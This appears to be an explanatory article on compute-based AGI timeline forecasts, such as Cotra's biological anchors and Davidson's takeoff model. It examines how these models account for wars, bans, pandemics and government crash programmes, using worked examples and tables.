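# How compute-based AGI timeline models treat wars, bans, pandemics and mobilization

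## How compute-based timeline models work and what a shock term would add

Compute-based timeline models forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. They are based on the observation that, since about 2010, developers have improved AI largely by training bigger systems with more computation, or "compute". Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a system with that ability, projects how much a developer will be able to buy each year, and looks for the first year in which the developer could buy enough. The forecast is usually for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.

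By 2022, work on AI governance was already drawing on the best known of these forecasts, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Such forecasts consist almost entirely of trends, such as rising spending, cheaper chips and more efficient software. Wars, bans, pandemics and state crash programmes are events that don't fit naturally into a trend line, but they could matter a good deal. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind notable AI models depends on chips from a single foundry in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would flatten the trend lines, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project might steepen them.

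### Three factors and a threshold

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* contains the barest version of the common skeleton. In slightly different letters:

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

S is the money a developer spends on compute for one training run in year t. H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 in some base year. TAI becomes achievable in the first year when E exceeds a requirement, T.

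Physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform, is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency (A) gives effective compute. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines an efficiency gain as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. If a new method halves the compute needed, A doubles, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶.

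In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky makes the comparison in dollars. He places the date at the point when AI labs can afford to train a human-brain-sized model on the hardest tasks people do.

Estimates of T differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters therefore repeatedly draw random values for T and the growth rates, then report the share of draws in which E has passed T by a given year. They also cap willingness to spend, the most a developer would pay for one run, usually at some share of national or world output. Without a cap, the spending trend would soon exceed the output of the whole economy. A shock such as a depression need not slow developers while they spend only a small share of world output, but once they reach the cap, their spending can grow only as fast as output does, so a depression would slow it immediately.

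The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, as this example shows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49×. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3× to 4× a year, and the example uses 3×.

| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
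|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | about 15.6× | 1.19 |

Spending and hardware together increase training compute 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch finds for frontier language models. If, for illustration, the requirement is six orders of magnitude above today's largest training run, developers reach it in about five years at 1.19 orders of magnitude a year. Spending accounts for nearly half of that growth and better chips for about a seventh.

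The estimate in the algorithms row is the least certain. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. The wait in the example falls to three and a half years at 10× and rises to almost six at 2×.

Errors of this kind have already distorted forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that two of the leading models expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, while the rate based on Epoch's data was 10.7×. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take roughly 22 years to close at the first rate and 12 at the second. Anyone adding shocks to these models should keep in mind that a bad estimate of one growth rate, mostly for algorithms, shifted the date by a decade without any war or ban.

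### Feedback inside the model, shocks from outside it

Economists have long distinguished what a model's equations generate from what comes from outside them. In a very simple growth model, output equals a constant times the stock of capital. People invest part of the output, which adds to capital and so increases the output available to invest. This loop is endogenous feedback. Run for a century, the equations produce a smooth exponential curve with no wars in it, because they have no term that could generate one.

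Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, puts the wars in. His purpose was to explain why shares have returned so much more than government bills, but the device is general. In the version with investment, capital grows each year by

growth = i − δ − v

where i is investment per unit of capital, δ is ordinary wear, and v is zero in nearly every year. With a small probability p, v takes a large value b instead, and a disaster wipes out that fraction of the capital stock. The equations do not produce p and b. Barro takes them from history, which makes the disaster an exogenous shock.

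Barro counted every fall of 15 percent or more in output per person across 35 countries in the twentieth century, leaving out five slumps that followed demobilization. The remaining 60 episodes imply a 1.7 percent chance per country per year. The falls ranged from 15 to 64 percent and averaged 29 percent. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) later used output data for 40 countries. Barro's model treats disasters as instantaneous, though the real ones took years. He acknowledges that a better model would have a normal state and a crisis state, with a probability of moving from each to the other. Letting disasters last three or five years barely changed his results for asset prices. Duration matters for an AGI arrival date, however, because a ten-year ban could delay it much longer than a one-year ban. A full shock term for AI therefore needs a probability, a size and a duration.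 The probability is usually expressed as a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet.

A model without a shock term can overestimate growth. Barro calculated that measuring growth only in disaster-free periods overstates it by about half a percentage point a year, an effect he calls moderate. AI forecasters have a similar sampling problem. Epoch's compute trend starts in 2020, so it includes a pandemic, during which growth continued, but no war between great powers and no ban on large training runs.

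Using Barro's numbers would change little, though. A 29 percent loss of compute is 0.15 orders of magnitude, which growth at the rate in the example above would make up in under seven weeks. A shock term is therefore worth adding only for events that would hit AI much harder, or for much longer, than the economy as a whole. The obvious candidate is a disruption at the one foundry AI depends on. That foundry is based in Taiwan, where output per person fell by 51 percent between 1942 and 1945, according to Barro's table.

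The same war brought robust economic activity to the United States. Barro's model includes disasters but leaves out sudden gains, or "bonanzas". He notes that adding gains of the same size and probability would hardly change his asset prices, because people value a windfall less than they fear a collapse. The omission matters more for AI forecasts, where an order of magnitude of compute gained affects the forecast date as much as one lost.

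AI timeline models can include feedback loops. Karnofsky describes one that a simple projection of trends may miss. AI that falls short of the final goal could still earn a lot of money and help researchers make compute cheaper, so developers could afford bigger models sooner. Epoch contrasts its own extrapolation with models that "endogenize" investment and research, meaning that they calculate both within the model. A model can include these loops and still leave out shocks such as wars and bans.

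Whether an event counts as a shock also depends on the model. In 2023 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year, compared with about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surge is a shock in a model that extrapolates chip sales, but not in one where better AI attracts more money, because that model already includes the cause. Bans and crash programmes are similarly hard to classify, since a government might adopt either in response to advances in AI.

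Even a truly external shock can change behaviour before it happens. In Barro's model with investment, a higher risk of disaster makes sufficiently cautious people save more, which raises growth, but the disasters themselves lower it, so the net effect could go either way. Chip buyers who fear a war over Taiwan may stockpile, which would change the forecast even if no war occurred.

### Level, growth rate and permission

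On a logarithmic chart of effective compute against time, outside events leave three different marks.

| What changes | Delaying event | Accelerating event | Mark on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | A war destroys data centres | A state pools several firms' chips for one run | The line drops or jumps, then keeps its old slope |
| Growth rate | A recession slows investment | A crash programme pays for faster building | The line tilts for as long as the event lasts |
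| Permission | A treaty bans training runs above some size | A government repeals a limit that was holding developers back | The line may not move, but crossing the threshold counts only while training is legal |

Real events mix these. Losing the Taiwanese foundry would leave every existing data centre running, so it would begin as a shock to growth. The effect would be quick. If chip sales grow 2.5× a year, chips sold in the past twelve months provide about three-fifths of all the computing power ever sold, and without new chips that growth would stop.

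How quickly the line recovers from a drop in level depends on adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding a stock quickly. Barro assumes these costs are zero, but AI developers face them. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

The effect of a shock to growth depends mainly on whether algorithms keep improving while compute stalls. In the worked example, halving the growth of physical compute cuts the growth of effective compute from 1.19 to 0.84 orders of magnitude a year, a loss of 30 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies a larger slowdown. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people.

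Some experimental evidence supports this. Ho cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gains like that appear only if somebody keeps scaling up. Ho is rightly wary of relying on a single study that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. But if the finding holds, a model with three independent factors understates both the harm from a chip shortage and what a crash programme in chips would achieve.

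Permission differs from the other factors because a ban can leave affordability unchanged. Developers could keep buying chips for other uses and might already be past the threshold when the ban ended. But if investors expected the ban to last, they would stop paying for the chips.

### Four ways to treat a shock

The most transparent way to model shocks is an explicit term with a stated probability, size and duration. A reader who thinks war is twice as likely can double its probability and see how the forecast changes. Barro could estimate the probability of economic disasters from sixty past episodes, but there is no comparable record of bans on AI training, so their probability is largely a matter of judgement.

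Many modellers instead absorb shocks into a prior, putting a wide probability distribution on spending or hardware and assuming that its lower tail covers bad outcomes. This is convenient but loses detail that matters. In Epoch's interactive model, each simulated future draws a single growth rate for world output, so a poor draw produces decades of slow growth, whereas a war would cause a collapse and then a recovery. The model also draws its spending and hardware parameters separately, although a war over Taiwan would hit both together. Readers usually cannot tell whether a wide distribution was meant to account for wars or only for ordinary uncertainty about the trend.

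A timeline model that leaves out shocks gives a conditional forecast, which holds only if no shock occurs. Alexander defends background assumptions of this sort by comparing them to the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. That defence is reasonable for meteors but weaker for events with a real chance of happening within the forecast period, because the conditional and unconditional forecasts can then differ noticeably. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of TAI by some year if no shock occurs, and there is a 20 percent chance of a war that would cut the figure to 30 percent. The unconditional chance is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30, or 46 percent. If the shock were instead a mobilization that raised the figure to 70 percent, the unconditional chance would be 54 percent. Epoch AI's guide criticizes the biological anchors report for ignoring outside events that could "hamper development",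 but that criticism does not mention events that could speed it up.

Last, a forecaster can run the model and then adjust its answer by hand to reach what forecasters call an all-things-considered view. This adjustment can account for any factor, but it is hard to check. An adjustment for "factors outside the model" may have nothing to do with wars or bans. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one forecaster moved a median date back by about a year and a half for such factors, citing mainly possible mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data.

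### The models

Six forecasts, or families of forecasts, use all or part of this structure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimates the compute requirement from the computation done by human brains and by evolution. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model adds feedback loops in which partly capable AI speeds up investment and research. Epoch's Direct Approach derives the requirement from scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's compute and its errors. GATE, also from Epoch, models the growth of AI compute as part of the whole economy. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's 2023 forecast breaks the arrival of AGI into a chain of conditions and gives separate probabilities for war, pandemic and regulation. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, at a pace that depends on compute, human labour and automated research.

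## The biological anchors report

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report of more than 200 pages on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. The foundation wanted a forecast to guide its spending. Cotra said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a plausible case for TAI within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk, and spending it on particular institutions and techniques. If TAI were at least 30 years away, slower projects such as work with high-school students would look better. Cotra thought people should remain very uncertain after reading the report, and in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

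Cotra counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy, she forecasts the year when a developer could afford to train a single AI model that would have this effect once many copies were at work. Her forecast is therefore about affordability, which strongly affects what outside events it can account for.

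### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the human brain, which proves that general intelligence is possible. She estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so she assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, to run. Training the model takes far more compute, and how much more depends on whether training resembles a child growing up, the whole of evolution, or something in between. Each comparison is an "anchor".

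Four of the six anchors share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the model performs while processing what a person takes in during one second. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of such seconds that must pass before developers can tell whether a change to the model helped. D is the number of stretches of that length the model must learn from, and it rises with the model's size. With D at 22 trillion, roughly the report's median, and H at 30 seconds, the formula gives about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Raising H to one year multiplies that result by a million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula and start from an estimate of total computation.

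The table also shows how quickly she expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement, and by how much at most.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100× |
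| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× |
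| All of these too low | None | Not estimated | 10% | | |

Cotra also gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the compute used to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

The last row allows only for the technical problem being harder than the anchors imply, not for wars or bans. Cotra gives a 10 percent chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, and she thought 25 percent defensible. If it is too low, she assumes that TAI does not arrive this century, which caps the forecast at 90 percent. A forecaster who wanted to include a world war would have to lower the forecast further.

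### What a developer can afford

The other half of the model projects how much compute a developer could buy. It begins in 2025 because Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. She puts the largest training run of 2025 at $1 billion and doubles this every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the largest economy, which she assumes grows 3 percent a year. The model also assumes that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by roughly six orders of magnitude, which would take about half a century at that pace. For most anchors, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years.

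A simplified run combines these pieces. It uses the medium-horizon anchor, which carries the most weight, and counts algorithmic progress from 2020. Each quantity grows at a constant rate until it reaches its limit. The limit on spending is based on the size of the US economy, which was about $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Medium-horizon requirement |
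|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The gap starts at about seven orders of magnitude and closes in about 2044. Spending reaches its ceiling two years earlier, and by then algorithmic progress has also reached the model's limit, so most of the remaining reduction comes from cheaper chips.

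With these inputs, effective compute grows by only about 2.3× to 2.6× a year after 2025. This is below the 3.6× that Alexander attributes to Cotra's and Davidson's models, and far below the roughly 15× in the worked example based on recent data. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges Cotra's inputs for spending and chip prices close to what happened and attributes most of the error to the input for algorithmic progress.

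Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image classifiers, the programs that label pictures. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, which is a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not yet optimize for one directly, as they could for a narrow benchmark. This argument was reasonable, but it led her to adjust in the wrong direction. As Alexander explains, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component.

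### The forecast and the events it leaves out

For each year, the model uses the weighted mixture of anchors to calculate the probability that affordable compute exceeds the requirement. Epoch AI reports probabilities of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The forecast passes 10 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published conservative and aggressive sets of inputs, which give medians of about 2090 and 2040.

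Almost all the spread in this forecast comes from the compute requirement, whose distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. The affordability inputs are single values. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who argued that fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency made the model overconfident.

Cotra's best-guess model varies only how difficult TAI turns out to be. In every simulated future, the economy grows 3 percent a year, chips get cheaper on the same schedule and spending follows the same path. None of these futures includes shocks such as recessions, blockades or crash programmes. Many other models use a wide distribution over spending or hardware, which arguably leaves some room for bad luck.

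Cotra writes in the report that the model excludes "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Given the model's inputs, "normal progress" means the smooth trends in spending, prices and algorithms, so the forecast is conditional on those trends continuing. Her wording covers only delays, but an event that sped up research would also break the trends. Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, later objected that regulation could matter too much to leave out.

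Cotra did consider some outside events when deciding how far to trust the model's output. According to Epoch AI, she thought its probability of TAI was too high in the early years, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could get in the way, and too low in the later years, because researchers would probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020. The report doesn't estimate how likely regulation is or how long it would delay TAI.

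Both corrections reflect the gap between when TAI becomes affordable and when it is developed. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that development might come later because developers might have the money and know-how to train the model but lack the data or simulated environments they need. It might also come earlier, if a collection of specialized models, perhaps with some conventional programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. Under the anchors' assumptions, researchers would need about two to five years of trying to turn sufficient compute into a transformative model.

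A ban on large training runs is one example of this gap. If governments prohibited runs above 10²⁹ FLOP for ten years from 2034, but chip sales and budgets carried on as before, the model's forecast would not change, and TAI would still become affordable in the mid-2040s. A war that destroyed chip factories is easier to represent, because a user could lower the FLOP-per-dollar line. The user would have to choose the new line by hand, and the model does not estimate how likely such a war is.

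These considerations seem to have changed Cotra's own view very little in 2020. She later wrote that the model's results had been roughly the same as her all-things-considered probabilities at the time. She told Filan that the uncertainty from outside the model was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within it. That judgement was sound in 2020, because a five-year interruption matters little when the requirement might be 10²⁸ or 10⁴¹ FLOP. It is less sound now. Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a five-year interruption is large relative to that range.

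Some of the report's defenders never treated its forecast as a precise date. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. But shocks also make bounds less reliable, since a long ban could delay TAI past a late bound and a crash programme could bring it about before an early one.

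### The Manhattan Project as a ceiling

State mobilization enters the model through the spending ceiling of 1 percent of GDP, which Cotra set by looking at past megaprojects, in particular the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the history of arms races, puts the spending on such a project in its peak year at about 0.4 percent of US GDP. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander's summary of the report on Astral Codex Ten, gives about 0.5 percent for the Manhattan Project. Cotra's ceiling is therefore at least double the precedents, and it applies to the compute for a single training run, whereas the historical figures cover whole programmes.

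She considered tying the ceiling to world output instead. She thought the percentage would then have to be lower, because the whole world would probably coordinate less well than something the size of a nation. National GDP also offered more historical comparisons. She said she was pretty uncertain about the choice.

Governments paid for the Manhattan Project because of a war and for Apollo because of a rivalry with the Soviet Union. Both budgets rose steeply to a peak and then fell. Cotra's model draws on the size of these projects but leaves out the circumstances that produced them. In the model, spending doubles every two years until it passes the historical peaks, without any event to trigger the growth, and then stays at 1 percent of GDP for the rest of the century. Commercial profit might well justify that level, since a company that expected to automate much of the economy would have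 reason to spend more than any government spent on the Moon. Still, the model assumes something like permanent mobilization from the early 2040s while assigning no probability to mobilization as an event.

The difference is largest in the years when a crash programme would matter most. The ceiling has no effect on the simplified run above until about 2042. If the US government spent 1 percent of GDP on one training run in 2027, it would spend about $260 billion, 130 times the $2 billion that the model projects for a developer that year. Effective compute would immediately rise by two orders of magnitude. The ceiling allows this spending, but the two-year doubling time keeps the model from reaching it for another 15 years.

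Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by contrast, treats mobilization as an event at a particular moment. The US government starts a project that combines private companies' AI resources, and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Of these features, only the level of investment has any counterpart in Cotra's report. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a programme of this kind its top recommendation to Congress.

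### Revisions by hand

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. She now gave it a probability of about 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reason was that she had lowered her bar for how capable a model must be to be transformative. In the report she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could then help develop the remaining capabilities. In her example, a field that would take ten years to produce an AI scientist would take only one if it suddenly acquired AI developers that made it work ten times faster.

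A narrower job should also need a smaller model, and coding gives quick feedback, so shorter training horizons became more plausible. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected.

Other evidence pointed to later dates. New scaling results implied that large models needed more training data than the report had assumed, and companies had been slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into products. A downturn in the technology market also led her to lower her estimate of the chance that anyone would carry out a $1 billion training run by 2025.

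The downturn is a small example of a shock that a forecaster accounts for by hand. The model has no equation for technology share prices, so Cotra judged what their fall meant for one input and adjusted her view. This works reasonably well for an event already under way. A forecaster can hardly do the same for a war that has not started without guessing its probability, and she would then be adding a shock term without writing it down.

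The adjustment also had no set duration, though it might have needed a short one. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and chip sales surged in 2023, so anyone who had read the downturn as a lasting change in willingness to spend would have been wrong within about a year. A hand adjustment can easily blur the difference between a temporary dip that delays a billion-dollar run by a year and a permanently longer doubling time.

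Some readers noticed that Cotra's new forecast added 3.75 percentage points a year to the probability of TAI in the late 2030s, but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. She replied that budgets were rising fast from a low base, so each year of the boom added a lot to the chance of TAI. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a model, and further increases would be hard. In her view the boom was "pretty unsustainable" unless it led to TAI. On this account, limits on spending would eventually cause a slowdown even without a recession or war.

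By 2026 the 2040 median looked late as well. Alexander says the report's original date is no longer plausible and guesses that Cotra's timelines are now shorter than those she gave in 2022. He also argues that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought the 2020 model very close to current expectations, so leaving out shocks was not what made it wrong.

Cotra went on to lead Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety in 2024. In a more recent interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, she and Rob Wiblin discussed what people should do during the transition to transformative AI. They contrasted an outcome in which progress slows down with one in which progress continues unchecked and people hand AI systems the power to take over. Such a slowdown is a choice people make in response to AI, so it would fit poorly in the 2020 report's category of exogenous events.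 The report also has no feedback that could produce it.

### Superforecasters' inputs

One exercise suggests how far pessimism about the inputs alone can move the model's result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of its questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the institute put the superforecasters' answers into the model but kept Cotra's compute requirements, because the tournament had not asked about them.

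| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $10 million to $70 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |

The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve at a different rate than Cotra assumed. Their inputs moved the median to about 2090, four decades later than hers and about the same as the median from her conservative settings.

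Spending accounts for most of the gap between the superforecasters' figures and Cotra's. At the superforecasters' median rate of spending growth, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. In the simplified version of her model, the same run costs about $510 billion, or 1,700 times as much. The slower fall in chip prices adds a further factor of only about 15 over the same period. Spending would still be below $20 billion in 2100, so the ceiling of 1 percent of GDP no longer matters.

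The delay comes from decades of slow growth from a low starting level, so the result is not an estimate of what a war or ban would do. Superforecasters who expected a depression would have entered low figures for spending, as would those who thought AI was a poor investment, and the median does not separate the two groups. The inputs have also proved inaccurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and Epoch estimated in 2026 that training costs double about every seven months.

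Even these inputs do not reproduce what the superforecasters believed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, when asked directly in a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75 percent for TAI by 2070, while the experts in the tournament gave 16 percent. A 3.75 percent probability is hard to reconcile with a broad forecast centred on 2090. The rest of the superforecasters' doubt must come from something the exercise did not change, such as a higher compute requirement or a longer gap between being able to afford TAI and developing it.

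## Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

In Cotra's model, spending on AI follows a fixed path however well AI performs. Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced that path with a loop in which better AI attracts more money and does some of the research that improves it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) mainly wanted to know how long the takeoff to AGI would last. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by the wages people earned for it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from the change and could make it within a year.

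Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives a median takeoff of about three years. Its median date for full automation is 2043, a decade earlier than the date he derives from Cotra's framework. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website gives slightly different medians, 3.6 years for takeoff and 2045 for full automation. Progress in the model is continuous but can be very fast, and Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest.

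The loop already accounts for some of the money that an alarmed or ambitious government would spend, but not for the effects of a war that cut off the supply of chips.

### One turn of the loop

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20 percent of tasks. Suppose the largest training run has just reached the lower figure.

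At this point in the model, developers can automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work if they have enough chips to run AI in place of the workers, which they nearly always do in the simulations. The workers move to the other 80 percent of tasks, so each of those tasks gets 1.25 times as much labour. If AI also did 1.25 times as much work on the tasks it took over, total output would rise by the same factor. AI could do far more of those tasks than people did, but the tasks it cannot do limit the gain. In a simplified version of the model, Davidson puts the largest possible gain at 1.25 cubed, or about 1.95 times.

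Davidson applies the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms, where he assumes tasks are somewhat easier to automate. In his example, AI that can automate 20 percent of the economy's tasks might already have automated 40 percent of research tasks. By his formula, research per year would then rise by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6.

Past data suggest how much this extra research helps. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in FLOP per dollar. For software, Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative research produces 1.25 doublings in algorithmic efficiency. Economic growth also matters. If it rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run grows 4 percentage points faster. These gains make the next training run bigger, so the resulting AI automates more tasks and the loop repeats.

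Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* includes a simpler equation for software research that makes the acceleration easy to see:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

Research input grows at (1 − f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI performs. If L grows at 25 percent a year and C at 100 percent, research input grows at 25 percent with no automation and at 40 percent with a fifth of the tasks automated. (These are continuous rates, so 100 percent means multiplying by 2.7 in a year.) Once the faster research has had time to build up, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.4 years instead of every 2.2.

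With Davidson's best-guess inputs, rising human investment alone would take AI from 20 percent of tasks to all of them in about 12 years. This falls to about five years when the model includes automation speeding up AI development.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the equations calculate capital, compute and automation at each step, but labour supply and general productivity are set outside the feedback loop. Those two grow smoothly, and without AI they would make the world economy grow about 3 percent a year. The model therefore has much more feedback than Cotra's but, like hers, has no recessions. If a user added a setback, the loop would magnify it, because a smaller training run this year means less automated research next year.

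### When the world wakes up

Davidson expects investment to speed up once powerful people grasp what AI could be worth, a change he calls "wake up". The model triggers this when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, even if few firms have adopted it. He values each percent at roughly $500 billion a year in wages, so the trigger is AI that could do about $3 trillion worth of work a year.

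The growth rates below are again continuous. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes them as wild guesses that draw on weakly relevant data.

| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| World production of chips | Semiconductor revenue grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 | 22% |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest run | None from 2030 onwards | 75%, until the share reaches about a tenth |
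| Hardware research | 4% | 17% |
| Software research | 20% | 25% |

The first two rows together determine spending on the largest run. It grows at 97 percent at first, or 2.6× a year. When one run is using a tenth of the world's computing power, the growth falls to 22 percent, or about 1.25× a year. (Elsewhere the report derives 110 percent for the second row, which would make the early growth faster still.)

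In Davidson's model, world spending on compute stops growing faster than the economy when it reaches 10 percent of world output, currently about $10 trillion a year. The largest training run is capped at a tenth of that, which is 1 percent of world output or about $1 trillion. The text is inconsistent, since other passages use 30 percent for all compute and therefore 3 percent for one run. Even the lower cap is four times Cotra's, which Davidson converts to 0.25 percent of world output. He justifies the higher cap by pointing to the income AI would already be earning. About 60 percent of output now goes to wages, and if AI did the work that brains do, people might pay a comparable amount to rent chips. Most simulations reach AGI before spending reaches the cap.

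Recent investment fits this part of the model poorly. Training costs have been growing about 3.5× a year, faster than Davidson expected even after the world woke up to AI's potential. Investors also moved well before AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, which is his trigger. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023, although in the middle of that year he thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of those tasks. His single threshold looks too late, and a series of smaller wake-ups would probably fit better.

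### War and government in the ramp

State mobilization is part of the justification for this ramp. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the actors who will wake up are the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries. In the report, their motives are strategic as well as economic and include military uses of AI.

Davidson also used munitions production in the Second World War to estimate how fast the world could expand chip production. Munitions output grew at 20 to 45 percent a year in most of the countries he examined, and at up to 80 percent in the United States, which started from a lower base. He settled on 20 to 30 percent as a guide for chips, because they have a more complicated supply chain and manufacturers cannot refit ordinary factories to make the best ones. He then averaged the midpoints of three ranges to get 22 percent: this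 one; 15 to 30 percent, based on the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips; and 10 to 25 percent, based on the time it takes to build a chip factory.

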